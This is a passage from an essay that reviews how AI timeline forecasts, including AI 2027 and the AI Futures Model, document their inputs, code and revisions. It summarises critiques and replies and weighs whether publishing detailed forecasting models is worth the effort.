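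The Project apologised for the error but argued that it had made the team's case look weaker. The model's central path had shorter horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date. That is correct, but results well above the central path would also have shown that the model's forecast for 2025 was too slow. Readers could not see either point from the graph. The team has since added real model runs to the graph. Lifland had planned to use one from the start but ran out of time before the launch.

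A second mismatch concerned RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which predicted that AI would reach the level of the best human between early 2026 and early 2027. Instead of this result, the program used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, with 80% ranges of September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

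titotal first claimed that the write-up left these dates out, then found them in a table and corrected the critique. The Project pointed out that the forecasters' dates differed from each other, which would have been impossible if they had come straight from the fit. It also agreed that the text had been unclear. Both sides have a point, since the information was there but a reader had to compare a table, a graph and the program to understand it. One sentence saying that the forecasters had adjusted the dates by hand would have prevented the dispute.

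The fit also depended on a guess about the highest score AI could reach. The team assumed 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that the choice made little difference. But the target score was 1.5, so AI would never have reached it under a ceiling below 1.5. The team replied that its claim covered only the range it had tested, and clarified the text. A sensitivity test can mislead readers if the modeller reports the result without the range.

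Even public code may not reproduce a published number. titotal noticed that the AI 2027 program seemed to start each simulation from the computer's current date, so the same code could give a different forecast a month later. Kwa's note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 further down. It also gives two upper limits for the gain in software efficiency, 10 million-fold and 100 million-fold. These are small slips, but a reader can't tell which figures came from the final run. Tadepalli avoids this problem by providing code for all his figures and tables.

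Running a model backwards is another check that takes little effort. Lifland had not done this before AI 2027 appeared, and the Project acknowledges that it would have exposed the error in how the model calculated AI's effect on research. Before testing the corrected calculation, the team collected six people's estimates of how much past AI systems had sped up research, so that it could compare the results with them.

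### The model's forecast and the author's

When AI 2027 appeared, readers could find five different dates for the superhuman coder.

| Source of the date | Superhuman coder arrives |
|---|---|
| The scenario | March 2027 |
| Time-horizon method, median with Lifland's inputs | August 2027 |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps method, median with Lifland's inputs | December 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's overall median | 2028 |
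| Lifland's overall median | 2030 |

The dates are consistent. The scenario is one possible future, set close to the year the team considered most likely. A median can be much later than the most likely year if there is a substantial chance of a long delay. This distinction was in the website's first footnote, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Many people missed the footnote, and in November 2025 the team added a longer explanation to the website.

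Forecasters should also give reasons for their overall forecasts. titotal did not assess these forecasts because the write-up contained little explanation beyond a mention that they allowed for factors such as geopolitics and the economy. The AI Futures team did better in December 2025, when Lifland listed his reasons for putting his median for the automated coder later than the model's, which was late 2030. Readers who reject his reasons can use the model's date instead.

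### What moved the forecast in April 2026?

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project published a revision that comes close to the seventh item on the list. The team gave four main reasons for moving Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028:

- It switched to METR's newer set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
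- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder needs from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

New measurements account for the first two changes and much of the third. The fourth is a judgment about what the measurements mean, so another forecaster could accept all the data and still require three years. The update doesn't break the shift down by cause, so readers can't see how much of it depends on this judgment.

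The table gives a rough estimate of the time until AI systems reach the required horizon, if they start from an 80% horizon of two hours and each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before. For simplicity, the estimate leaves out AI's help with research and changes in spending.

| Required horizon | First doubling takes 5.5 months | First doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | 42.5 months | 30.9 months |
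| One year of work | 38.8 months | 28.2 months |

Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about 14 months. If the doubling time is changed first, it accounts for 11 or 12 of those months and the lower requirement for about 3. With exponential growth, lowering the requirement would matter more, bringing the date forward by six to nine months. In this simplified version, a reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo about the requirement can still accept most of the revision. The team could have run the same test on its full model and published the result.

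A breakdown would also help readers check for double counting. Opus 4.6 influenced three inputs to the forecast: it was a new data point and a reason for both the shorter doubling time and the lower requirement. This can be legitimate, because a system may be more useful than its measured horizon suggests, but readers should know about it.

The update moves Lifland's median from early 2032 to mid-2030, but in December he had given it as mid-2032, so it is unclear whether he revised it by about a year and a half or by two years. Giving each forecast a version number and an exact date would remove this ambiguity.

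Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead made a larger change in August 2026. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more ways to forecast the automation of coding, one from AI companies' revenue and one from the uplift that AI gives programmers. They gave uplift the most weight, partly because the uplift an automated coder would provide is clearer than the time horizon it would need, though they noted that time horizons are easier to measure. After a change like this, the difference between the old and new medians reflects both new evidence and a new method. Running the old inputs through both versions would separate the two effects.

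### Six models compared

The table compares the main models with the list, combining related items.

| Model | Inputs and distributions | Equations and code | Deciding inputs | Judgment and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Reasons for the values; Davidson admits that the evidence for the compute gap is weak | Equations written out; interactive website | Training requirement and compute gap | Davidson's own percentiles beside the simulation's; report and website give different medians |
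| GATE | Published values and ranges, some borrowed from studies of the whole economy | Equations in the paper; interactive website | Users can vary the inputs themselves | Meant mainly for exploring scenarios |
| AI 2027 model | Separate estimates from each forecaster; two important inputs had no distribution | Hardly any equations; public code that did not match the text and graph | Few tests at first, more in May 2025 | Separate overall forecast with few reasons; the December 2025 reply gives the size of the corrections |
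| AI Futures Model | Team states that many values are guesses | Detailed explanation; interactive website | Sensitivity analysis; main inputs have prominent controls | Adjustments explained; revisions list causes but not their sizes |
| Kwa's model | Educated guesses; one unexplained shape for all | Reasons for each main equation; public notebook | β and the speed of automation | Kwa puts little weight on the exact date |
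| Tadepalli's model | Source for every input; some shapes unexplained | Equations with proofs; code for all figures and tables | Efficiency growth | Warns that 49% is not a probability; gives no forecast of his own |

The models' documentation is strongest on equations and, except in the original AI 2027 model, on which inputs matter. It is weakest on why the distributions have the shapes they do. Tadepalli, for example, takes the spread of efficiency growth from published error ranges but gives no reason for drawing σ evenly between 0 and 0.83. The table doesn't rank the models by accuracy, since a well-documented model can be wrong. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing for experiments, which could decide the outcome.

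### Is the extra disclosure worth the effort?

Full documentation can overwhelm readers, and few will study all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model. titotal made a related objection about the number of parameters in the AI 2027 model, which had at least nine when METR's record had 11 data points. The AI Futures Project replied that if it left out an important factor, it would have to adjust for it by intuition afterwards, where nobody could see the adjustment. This is a good reason to include the factor explicitly, but putting a guess in an equation does not make it more accurate. Modellers can limit the burden on readers by showing the three or four inputs that most affect the forecast next to it and listing the rest in a table for people who want to check the model.

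Disclosure also takes time, but probably less than one might expect. Kwa built and wrote up his model in about 15 hours, and he still published his inputs, his reasons for the equations, a sensitivity analysis and a notebook. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson only $500 each for their criticism, and fixing the problems they raised accounts for most of the 27-month shift in the time-horizon median. Withholding details can discourage this kind of scrutiny. When Lifland's revised model appeared in mid-2025, most of its new equations had no written explanation, so titotal decided not to examine it in depth.

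Interactive websites let readers move the sliders until they get the date they want, but modellers can do the same in private, and a public tool at least shows which values produce a given date. A website could discourage careless choices by showing how well the chosen settings fit past data. For example, if a reader makes each doubling of the time horizon 30% easier than the last, the curve fits the record poorly. This check doesn't work for a parameter such as λ, because steady growth doesn't determine its value. The website should mark such parameters so that readers don't mistake a good fit for evidence for the value they chose.

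The most serious objection is that a weak model should not influence people at all. titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good record of matching data before anyone bases decisions on it, and thinks the AI 2027 model had neither. That model reached a huge audience, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on it. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, because another set of precise dates would make people more overconfident, and instead recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

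Lifland replied that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone considering law school has to pay now for benefits that come over a whole career, so the choice depends on when AGI might arrive. A person who ignores the question is in effect assuming AGI is far off. Lifland also finds "extreme uncertainty" too vague to act on. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving during a three-year degree would be 0.3%, compared with 10% in his own example. He concludes that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

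Mowshowitz largely agrees. He argues that sharing probabilities and the reasons for them helps people make better decisions, even when the model fails the standards of physics. But he accepts titotal's point that essentially all the inputs should have been uncertain, and adds that this makes both much faster and much slower progress more likely. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Mowshowitz answered that titotal's critique was the peer review. In this case Mowshowitz has the better argument, since titotal found several of the problems in the program, which a journal's reviewers might never have opened.

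Publishing a model lets other people find its errors, whether they make the forecast too early or too late. Kokotajlo examined a sceptical forecast by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI. It assumed that running transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing as GPT-4, which Kokotajlo considered far too high. He could challenge this assumption because Sanders had published it. If Sanders had published only a date, they could have done little more than compare intuitions.

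However, a flawed model can be worse than intuition until someone finds the errors. In April 2025, Lifland's own median was 2030, later than either of his models' medians, because he suspected that they left out more causes of delay than of acceleration. The time-horizon method's corrected median is November 2029, which is closer to his intuitive estimate than to the method's original result. This doesn't show that 2030 is right, but readers given only the model's date would have missed a useful warning from the person who built it.
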